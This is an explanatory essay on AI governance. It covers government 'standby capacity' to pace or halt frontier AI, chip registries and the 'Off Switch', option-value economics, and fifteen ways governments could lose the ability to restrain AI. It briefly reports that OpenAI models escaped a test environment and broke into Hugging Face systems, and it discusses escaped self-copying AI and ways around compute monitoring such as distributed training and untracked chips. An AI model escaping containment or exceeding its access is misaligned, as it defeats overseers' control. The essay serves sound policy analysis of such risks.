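# Building the capacity to restrict AI before deciding whether to use it

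## What it means to build the capacity to restrict AI in advance

In AI policy, standby capacity is the information, equipment, staff and legal authority that a government assembles in advance so that it could restrict AI quickly if it later decided to. Researchers were arguing for it by 2025. It reached national politics on 28 July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

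The signers reasoned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, in which case AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society might then want more time. But any company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. So the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development, without necessarily imposing a halt (a coordinated stop).

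The July 2026 statement did not call for any company to slow down, and it did not specify a level of danger at which a slowdown should begin. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that it also left the pacing mechanisms undefined. This vagueness helped to gather signatures, since people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to prepare.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list from the first day, counted 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. A day later thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224, and by 2 August the blogger Simon Willison had 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Google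 and Meta employees signed as well, among them Meta's chief scientist. A tally that thezvi reprints, with staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the signers at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. That is a small share, though it includes the chief scientists of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Knowing, being able, being allowed, deciding

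A government that wants to be ready needs four separate things, and it can have any one of them without the rest.

A government that wants to be able to restrict AI needs to know who has the chips and the models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department signed agreements in May 2026 to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials can learn what a model can do from these tests, but testing alone does not give them the power to stop its development or use.

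A government needs equipment and staff to be able to restrict AI. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down an AI system confined to data centres is fairly straightforward technically. Almost any government could shut off the electricity to a building, but it might not know which building houses the dangerous system or have the legal authority to cut the power.

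Legal authority is the easiest part of this capacity for legislators to supply. A parliament could quickly cap the size of training runs without employing anyone able to tell whether a company had broken the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), a design for a "pause button", warns of such unenforceable laws. It also warns of the opposite case, in which companies disclose everything voluntarily but no regulator can act on it.

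Activation is the decision to put standby capacity into use, or to move from a milder restriction to a stricter one. A US president could make that decision, but it is unclear whether it would take effect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question whether a president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and under what legal powers.

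These parts take very different amounts of time to build. A leader can make a decision in an afternoon, and a legislature can pass a law in days in an emergency, but designing a new security feature, putting it into chips and installing those chips in data centres takes much longer. The case for building in advance therefore depends mostly on the slow parts.

### What does not count as standby capacity

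A restriction already in force differs from standby capacity, although both may rely on the same offices and powers. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The government was already using its power in that case, but the same power becomes standby capacity for a stricter measure if officials keep the staff and information that measure would need.

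Many plans for restricting AI exist on paper. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US watchdog that could screen models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published proposals it had worked out in about a week. In these proposals, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026) define pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level arrives in a given jurisdiction.

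By November two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), had a more concrete proposal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that the companies then move chips away from work on more capable models. In their example, a company cuts that work from 64 per cent of its computing to 19 per cent and gives most of the difference to serving customers. The design is usable, but it remains a plan until somebody hires the auditors and gives them access. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, wrote that no one yet knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. That seems too strong given Larsen and Dean's proposal, but it fairly describes what governments have ready.

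A third thing people confuse with standby capacity is a company's promise to pause. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of its safety policy. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the critical threshold, and OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But OpenAI itself judges whether its promise applies, and it can change the policy.

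The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar weakness. Six AI companies agreed to voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, the auditors could become part of a government's standby capacity, but until then their work depends on the companies' consent.

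### Why most proposals act on chips

Modern AI models run on AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations needed to train and run them. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres. Compute is the amount of calculation, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Compute is needed both to train a model and to run it afterwards, for instance to answer a question or write code. Running a trained model is called inference.

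A limit on training can prevent a more dangerous model from being built. Once such a model exists, Barnett and colleagues point out, the authorities have to control inference instead, and perhaps also post-training, the further training developers use to change what a finished model can do.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Regulatory proposals often use 10²⁵ FLOP for a single training run. Some also limit how fast a group of connected chips may calculate, such as 10²⁰ operations per second. Chips running continuously at that speed would reach 10²⁵ operations in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The speed limit therefore determines the least time a forbidden training run would take, and so how long inspectors would have to notice it.

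Compute thresholds measure danger only indirectly. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour them because a regulator can apply them before training starts, whereas tests of a finished model come late and may miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective each year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update its thresholds without a full vote of Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting them whenever a model matches earlier test results with less compute. Developers might also split one large training run into several smaller ones that each stay under the limit, which a threshold can't prevent unless someone adds up the compute used across the runs.

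Chips are a practical target for regulators. Frontier training needs so many of them that, as Barnett and Scher note, they are easy to count and hard to hide. A few dozen advanced plants make them, and a few buyers purchase the largest quantities and keep them in big data centres with heavy power connections. An algorithm, by contrast, can be sent in an email. The United States also has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). The US government could therefore restrict a large part of the world's supply by itself, though a worldwide halt would still need China's cooperation.

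Barnett and Scher are not certain this will last. More efficient algorithms could make small, untracked stocks of chips dangerous, and more countries may learn to make advanced chips.

### The "Off Switch" and its parts

The most ambitious proposal for standby capacity comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers expect AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction by default. Barnett and Scher, who work there, want an eventual worldwide halt but see too little political will for one, so they ask governments to preserve the option. Their "Off Switch" consists of the technology, laws and institutions that a legitimate authority would need to "shut down sufficiently dangerous AI projects" anywhere in the world, if it ever judged that necessary. They say building it does not entail shutting anything down immediately.

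With the Off Switch, authorities might stop one kind of AI work and leave others running, or stop it for months rather than decades. Barnett and Scher consider three uses: containing an emergency such as an AI that has escaped its developer, a pause of months to years, and a moratorium of years or longer. They also raise the possibility of a smaller first version that works only inside the United States. Standby capacity is a broader idea than the Off Switch, because it also includes preparing for national or much milder restrictions.

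On the technical side, Barnett and colleagues list 35 interventions and rate how ready each was in July 2025. Fifteen rate high, meaning they face no technological hurdle. Twelve rate medium and need significant engineering. Eight rate low and have no working prototype. An intervention can rate high before anyone has built it. Tracking chip shipments rates high, for example, and Barnett and colleagues urge governments to begin tracking chips internationally.

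The pause-button design of Al Ramiah and colleagues has eleven mechanisms. Five are technical: a sealed supervisor processor beside each chip, caps on the number of calculations, licences that expire after a set amount of computing, limits on how chips connect, and encryption that stops a trained model from running elsewhere without permission. Four trace equipment and users: monitoring of chip-making parts, a chip registry, a record of each chip's later owners, and identity checks on customers who rent compute. The other two, export controls and production controls, are legal.

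They estimate that expiring licences could arrive within a year through an update to existing chips, but this software version is easy to tamper with. The supervisor processor would resist tampering far better but needs several years of research. The two inventories are not fully independent, since Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from earlier work at Barnett and Scher's institute.

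The table covers the main components from both. Entries dated 2025 in the last column may be out of date, especially those on chips, because manufacturers have had more than a year to build what the researchers found missing then.

| Component | What it does | Readiness, July 2025 | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and shipment records | Show where chips go after sale | High | International version still a proposal, September 2025 |
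| Location verification by the chip | Checks that a chip is roughly where its owner says | Low | No working prototype, July 2025 |
| Data-centre inspections | Compare declared chips with chips on site | High | Proposal, July 2025 |
| Limits on chip-making equipment | Keep new producers from making advanced chips | Medium | In part, through export controls |
| Verified shutdown of chip plants | Cuts off new supply | High | Proposal, July 2025 |
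| Compute threshold | Sets the size of training run at which a rule applies | High | Yes, in the EU's AI Act |
| Capability threshold | Sets the model ability that triggers a response | Medium | In company policies, such as OpenAI's |
| Kill switches and network limits in data centres | Stop chips, or keep them from working as one large machine | High | Proposal, July 2025 |
| Hardware control in or beside the chip | Counts calculations and stops the chip at a limit | Low | No, September 2025 |
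| Government testing of models | Looks for dangerous abilities | High | In part: US agreements with companies, May 2026 |
| Auditors inside companies | Check safety practice from within | Medium | Begun at Anthropic, voluntarily, by November 2026 |
| Controlled access to models | Keeps powerful models from most users | High | Case by case: OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after US officials stepped in |
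| Limits on AI research | Slow the algorithms that make small numbers of chips dangerous | Medium | Voluntary trial: Anthropic's 14-day wait before new models help improve later ones |
| Emergency shutdown of an escaped AI | Finds and switches off copies outside their developer's control | No rating | No proven method once copies spread widely |

Law and activation hardly appear in the table because Barnett and colleagues set out to list technical requirements. They are also the areas where the least is in place as of late 2026. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined possible US legislation. According to the passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the government could use a defined administrative process to block both commercial releases and the training of frontier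 models inside companies when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Amodei opposes a halt, and he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean stopping training. Someone can therefore ask for the power to block training while hoping that nobody will use it to stop the field.

Staff would need funding as well as a mandate. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. According to Amodei, by November the United States had gone no further with China than taking steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

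## The economic argument for keeping the option open

A government that builds standby capacity to restrict AI pays now for powers it may never use. Since the 1970s, economists have had a theory of when such spending makes sense. They developed it for decisions about whether to build on wild land before anyone knows what the land is worth untouched. The theory applies whenever one of the choices is irreversible and better information will come later.

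### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, both published the idea. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, later worked out how it relates to the value of information in general. The model has two periods. In the first, a landowner either develops a tract, which is irreversible, or leaves it wild and can choose again in the second. The owner knows what development would earn today but not what the wild tract will be worth later, perhaps because nobody has studied the plants that grow there. Research between the two periods may resolve that uncertainty.

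Let B(0) be the second-period benefit of wild land and B(1) that of developed land. An owner who will learn nothing has to choose whichever is better on average. An owner who will learn the truth can wait and choose the better one in each case. Quasi-option value is the difference between the two:

Quasi-option value = E[max(B(0), B(1))] − max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)])

Here E stands for the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and max for the larger of two amounts. The result is never negative, because an owner who learns the truth can always ignore it. But only an owner who left the land wild benefits, because news about rare plants can't change the decision once the land is developed.

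Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied the formula to a remote tract in Mexico where a wild, perennial relative of corn grows. Their figures were partly hypothetical. They assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the tract would bring any benefit through a new kind of corn, and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would pay. The expected later benefit was $3.11 billion for development and $0.76 billion for preservation. Even so, the quasi-option value was $0.33 billion, so the owner should develop now only if the first-period benefit of development exceeds that of preservation by more than that amount.

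An irreversible action can still be justified under Arrow and Fisher's argument. As Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher wanted decision-makers to subtract the value of the lost flexibility from the benefits of acting, then weigh benefits against costs as usual.

In AI policy, the irreversible step could be the spread of a dangerous model or a failure to prepare. If training inspectors and setting up chip controls takes years, a government that does not start this year will not have them if a warning comes next year, and will have given up the option to restrict AI without deciding to.

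### What real-options theory adds

Companies face a similar problem. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) observed that companies usually cannot get their money back once they invest, but can often wait for news about prices and costs first. He and Avinash Dixit popularized this reasoning in a 1994 book on real options, so called because the chance to invest later resembles a financial option.

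Quasi-option value is only the gain from learning, given that one waits. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the gain from waiting minus what one could have earned by acting at once. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows the difference with a small example. A project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so starting today earns 1 on average. An investor who waits to learn the outcome invests only in the good case and earns 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. But money is worth less next period, and if the delay reduces its value by more than a third, the investor should start now, even though the quasi-option value is still positive.

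Standby capacity and an immediate pause both keep the option of stopping before a dangerous system exists. But a pause delays the benefits of AI from the first day, while standby capacity lets development continue as evidence comes in and delays the benefits only if it is activated.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, cites a 2004 argument by Adner and Levinthal that a real option needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what the holder can lose, and a meaningful decision still to come. A chip registry in a country whose government has no legal power to impose restrictions is not a real option, because it gives the government no credible right to act later. A power that officials are certain to use as soon as they have it is not a real option either, because it leaves no later decision to make.

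### Why expecting to learn does not always favour caution

When the choice is all-or-nothing, the original model supports being careful now on the grounds that we will know more later. Hanemann found that some of the model's conclusions change when the owner can develop the land by degrees.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies a society that consumes something which may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on total consumption over time, and later research will show how bad it is. The prospect of this research has two opposite effects on how much society should consume now. Society can put off sacrifices, since it will be able to cut back if the news is bad. But a society that plans to adjust to the news also takes on more risk later, for example by consuming heavily after good news, and this is a reason to consume less now.

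Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Risk aversion is how much someone dislikes a gamble, and prudence is how much more that person saves when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues proved that the prospect of better information brings prevention forward only if prudence is more than twice as large as risk aversion. In one standard family of preferences, where relative risk aversion is a single number, that number must be below 1. Above 1, expecting to learn is a reason to consume more today. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions restrictive but plausible.

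Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, wrote that the precautionary advice to keep options open has a "weak economic basis", because other effects also matter, such as people's wish to transfer more wealth to an uncertain future. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* defends the older view that favours flexibility and finds that it holds more widely than most economists recognise. The case for flexibility holds when information is worth more to a decision-maker who has more flexibility, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

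The sceptical result mainly weakens the argument for restricting AI now on the grounds that we will soon know more about it. It weakens the case for standby capacity less, because a chip registry or a trained inspector does not reduce anyone's use of AI, and a society that wants to learn before acting will need the capacity to act later.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that AI is dangerous, in which case it would cause 200 in harm if nobody restrained it. A restriction costs 20. It leaves 10 per cent of the harm (20) if the government has built capacity, and 80 per cent (160) if the government has to improvise. Capacity costs 1 to build. If AI is dangerous, a warning arrives in time with probability s. If AI is safe, having the capacity leads to a needless restriction with probability q.

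| Situation | Cost with capacity | Cost without capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, with a warning in time | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 + 160 = 180 |
| Danger, with no warning in time | 200 | 200 |
| No danger and no restriction | 0 | 0 |
| No danger, but a needless restriction | 20 | Assumed not to happen |

Capacity saves 140 when the danger is real and the warning comes in time. The probability of that is 0.1 × s, so the expected saving is 14s. Capacity loses 20 when AI is safe and the government restricts it anyway. The probability of that is 0.9 × q, so the expected loss is 18q. After the cost of building, the net value is:

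14s − 18q − 1

If warnings arrive early enough half the time and the capacity leads to a needless restriction in one out of ten safe cases, the capacity's net value is 7 − 1.8 − 1 = 4.2. If a needless restriction costs 100 instead of 20, the middle term rises from 1.8 to 9 and the net value falls to −3.

| Chance that a warning comes in time (s) | Highest q at which building pays, if a needless restriction costs 20 | The same, if it costs 100 |
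|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 14% |
| 50% | 33% | 7% |
| 25% | 14% | 3% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.4% |

If s is below about 7 per cent, building does not pay even with q at zero.

The 14 in the formula comes from quasi-option value. If no warning could come, a government with capacity would leave it unused, because the expected loss is 22 from restricting blindly and 20 from doing nothing. A warning that always came in time would reduce the expected loss to 4, so the information is worth 16 to this government. The same warning would be worth only 2 to a government without capacity, because its improvised restriction would barely help. The difference is 14. This fits the condition in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* that information is worth more to whoever has more flexibility.

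The cost of capacity hardly affects the conclusion. With s at 50 per cent and q at 10 per cent, capacity could cost five times as much and still be worth building. Other assumptions matter far more. If the probability of danger is 1 per cent instead of 10, the first term falls to 1.4s, and even with perfect warning q has to stay below about 2 per cent for capacity to be worth building. If an improvised restriction leaves 30 per cent of the harm instead of 80, the first term is 4s. So someone who thinks governments improvise well in a crisis has a good reason not to build, even if they take the danger seriously.

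The formula slightly understates the value of capacity because a government that restricts AI on poor evidence will sometimes be right by luck. If it restricts AI with the same probability q when the danger is real but no warning has come, this adds 16(1 − s)q to the value of capacity. When warnings are rare, that addition cancels most of the 18q term but much less of the 90q term.

### Whether the learning comes in time

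Some advocates of restriction doubt that a usable warning will come. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide halt, argues that the field has no reliable way to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. It therefore recommends conservative limits now rather than a later pause.

In the worked example, this argument fails when the probability of danger is 0.1, because restricting at once costs more than waiting even if no warning ever comes. It can succeed at 0.2. Restricting at once, with capacity, then has an expected cost of 25. Building capacity and waiting costs 41 − 32s if there are no needless restrictions, where s is the probability that a warning comes in time, so waiting is better only if s is above 0.5. Two people can therefore agree that capacity is worth having but disagree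 about whether to use it today, because they estimate the danger or s differently.

The argument also depends on where the information comes from. In the original land model, it arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) contrast this with oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough oil. If only development produces the information, the case for some development is stronger. They thought the information for most environmental decisions came more often from separate research. People learn a good deal about AI's dangerous abilities by building and testing more capable models, so a complete stop would also cut off part of the learning that is supposed to justify it.

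Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both kinds of learning in one model. A company learns about a technology by scaling it up, which is irreversible, and society learns by waiting, which delays the benefits. They write that moving more slowly now keeps open the option of halting later. They show that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance in each period and changes with the evidence. This result holds whatever the company knows privately and however much it discounts harm to others. The adaptive limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later without having committed to it in advance.

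However, the regulator in this model can see how far the technology has advanced and can impose an infinite penalty on any company that exceeds the cap. The result therefore assumes that the monitoring and enforcement that standby capacity is supposed to provide already exist.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) also finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the risks. The published version adds that when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth calls for slower adoption, so rapid progress in AI is not by itself a good reason to adopt it quickly.

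Learning of a danger is not enough if nobody can act on it in time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the length of any delay without knowing how productive safety research is. In his scenario, the most capable model, if unprotected, is about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Safety research using all of a company's compute halves the danger every 2.9 months, so it needs about 17 months to reach the limit. The company has 30 months in all, including a permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits.

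Gan also examines a policy under which a company does safety research first and then follows its original development path with a smaller share of its growing compute. If safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to work, the probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator knew that productivity was at this level, it could choose the version of the policy with the smallest loss to customers, which is only 4.1 per cent. These percentages are only as reliable as the judgments of the AI Futures Project, from which Gan takes his inputs. But the comparison suggests that governments could reduce customers' losses from a later restriction by first measuring how productive safety research is, which restricts nobody.

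Politics can also keep a government from acting on what it learns. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* uses a two-period model to show that precaution is right more often when the same decision-maker chooses in both periods, and that elected decision-makers apply it less often than would be best for society. A government that builds inspection capacity may be out of office when a warning comes, and its successor may not believe it.

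### Losses on the other side

People disagree about which AI developments would be irreversible, but restriction can also cause permanent losses. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy, like the harm it prevents, may be irreversible. Gollier and colleagues quote a similar point about pollution: a society that has invested in controls and then learns that the damage is low cannot get rid of the equipment at once.

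Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in the essay *Radical Optionality* for building government capacity while avoiding early regulation, and they give several examples of the harm caution can do. They write that overregulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented. Powerful AI might likewise avert a pandemic or a nuclear war, and deaths caused by delaying it could not be undone. A country that slows down may also permanently lose its lead over a rival. Gan's limit on delay represents this risk.

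Restrictions meant to be temporary can become permanent. Winter and Bullock observe that regulation tends to be harder to undo than people expect, and that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If lifting a restriction takes another act of Congress, a mistaken restriction could last for years. This is one reason to take the 100 in the worked example as seriously as the 20.

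When continuing AI development and halting it could both cause permanent losses, there is quasi-option value in keeping development going as well as in being able to stop it. This weakens the case for a halt today but leaves the case for unused capacity mostly intact, because unused capacity rules out neither continuing nor halting. The exception is q, the chance that having the capacity leads a government to use it needlessly.

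### The 95 per cent argument

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions. AI may transform society within ten years as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. Governments will have to oversee it in some way because it will have military uses. The institutions for this take years to build. They conclude that keeping options open is worth nearly any amount of public money and political effort. They argue that even if there is a 95 per cent chance that the money for a measure is wasted, a 5 per cent chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history justifies the cost a thousand times over.

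Parts of standby capacity are cheap. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The $84 million a year that IFP wants for the government's AI testing body is also small for a national budget. The cost of tamper-resistant chip controls is harder to estimate because they still need years of research.

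The arithmetic, though, depends on the size of the positive effect. For a 5 per cent chance of success to be worth a thousand times the cost, success has to be worth 20,000 times the cost. In the worked example, with perfect warning, capacity brings a gain of 14 for a cost of 1. A 5 per cent chance of that gain is worth 0.7, so the government should not build. If the danger costs 2,000 instead of 200, the same chance is worth 7 and the government should build. Anyone who accepts Winter and Bullock's assumptions will probably think the stakes are at least that high. But "some positive impact" is not enough to justify building, because a slight improvement in the outcome of an enormous event may still be too small to outweigh the cost.

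A more serious problem with the argument is its assumption that the other 95 per cent of cases are harmless. A useless laboratory wastes only the money spent on it, but a power to stop AI development may fail against a real danger and still work against a harmless company. In the worked example, if capacity has a 95 per cent chance of failing against the danger, it is worth 0.7s − 18q − 1, which is negative whatever s and q are.

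Higher stakes strengthen the case for building the capacity less than one might expect, because they probably also make a needless restriction more costly. If the danger costs 2,000, the value becomes 7s − 18q − 1, and with s at 50 per cent, building is worthwhile as long as q is below 14 per cent. But if a needless restriction costs 200 instead of 20, q has to stay below 1.4 per cent. The cost of building the capacity then matters little compared with the risk of misusing it.

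Winter and Bullock recognize part of this. They count lost innovation as a cost and warn governments against counterproductive measures. They propose reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, model testing, better hiring and stronger security at AI companies. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, and they point to the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company. They also address the objection that regulators with new powers will imagine problems that call for using them. They answer that elected politicians should provide oversight, though they admit they cannot rule out abuse.

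For the measures on their list, q is probably low, since a whistleblower law cannot halt an industry. The 95 per cent argument is therefore a good argument for paying testers and collecting reports, if the stakes are as high as Winter and Bullock believe. It does not apply to remote shutdown of chips or a legal power to block training, because a government would first need some evidence about how often it would use them by mistake.

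## How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Waiting for better information is worthwhile only if a government can still act when it arrives. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose that ability. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also proposed the Off Switch. By his definition, major governments have kept the option to restrain AI if they could still impose sufficient restrictions once they came to see further frontier development as an unacceptable risk.

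### The restrictions Barnett wants to keep possible

Barnett has in mind the worldwide halt proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which he wrote in 2025 with Aaron Scher and two other MIRI researchers. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also track new chips, inspect data centres, and restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or makes the rules easier to evade.

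The halt focuses on training, which is much easier to police than inference, so people could keep using existing models. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a cluster of only a few chips can then run it. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch every such cluster.

His term "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. By this standard, a model that is very good at AI research but otherwise harmless would already make restraint far harder.

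### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes 15 pathways in four groups and judges how reversible each one is.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners subvert the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Eroding thresholds | | Distributed training; failed limits on research | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer |
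| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can run and copy itself without people |
| Politics | Company influence; states refuse verification; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

Three of the four reversible pathways are political, and at least one of them already applies. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today. Leaders cannot withdraw an algorithm that thousands of people have read, but they can change their minds, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties.

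The pathways also make one another worse. Untracked chips matter more as algorithms improve, for example, because each chip can then do more.

### Chips that nobody is tracking

Governments could lose track of chips through smuggling, ordinary sales to many small buyers, or stockpiling by states before a ban. A state may also refuse to let a rival count the chips in its military data centres.

The absolute number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, reports in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the world had computing power equal to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The largest single site had about 300,000, less than 2 per cent. If inspectors found 99 per cent of the world's computing power, the missing 1 per cent would equal 157,000 H100s, which is enough to train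 a frontier model by Barnett's figures.

Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. The biggest developers are also spending more on it. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chips in large data centres are the easiest to find. Most chips are in US data centres, but Barnett warns that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. He is less worried about new chips, because few plants can make them and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

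### Training without a large data centre

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips training it exchange results after every step. Epoch AI calculates that if those exchanges ran over home internet connections, training a model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would take 5,000 years.

Distributed training methods reduce the traffic between sites. In one method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results. This cuts communication 500-fold with a small loss of quality, although the loss grows with the number of sites. Developers can also compress what the sites send, or split a model so that each participant holds only part of it.

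*Agora* (2026) describes a run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) in 40 days. No contributor ever had the whole model. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a larger run over ordinary internet links, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That run had about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to Clark (2026) in *ImportAI 449*.

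Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so these runs used roughly 2.6 × 10²² and 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Both would have needed approval under the 2025 agreement, but the first ran largely on hardware that a registry of AI chips might leave out. In the second, each participant was only slightly over the 16-chip limit, since a B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100. With somewhat smaller machines, every participant could have stayed outside the monitored data centres.

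In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs on these networks used about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models. The networks' runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because volunteers would have to assemble an enormous number of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train models of GPT-4's generation.

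Large companies work on the same methods for their own reasons. Google DeepMind (2026) described a system that trains across distant sites at internet-scale bandwidth and uses two generations of chips in one run. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or using intelligence agencies, but competent evaders might disguise the traffic. A volunteer network can also defeat a compute threshold without reaching the frontier, if dangerous capabilities come to require little enough compute.

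### How fast a threshold erodes

Algorithmic progress means that developers need less compute over time to reach a given capability. If reaching a capability takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, it will take C / rᵗ operations after t years.

If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP and efficiency improves threefold each year, three years of progress reduce the requirement by a factor of 27, to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would still prohibit that run. If efficiency improves 60-fold each year, the requirement falls by a factor of 216,000, to about 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is less than a twentieth of the level at which anyone would need permission.

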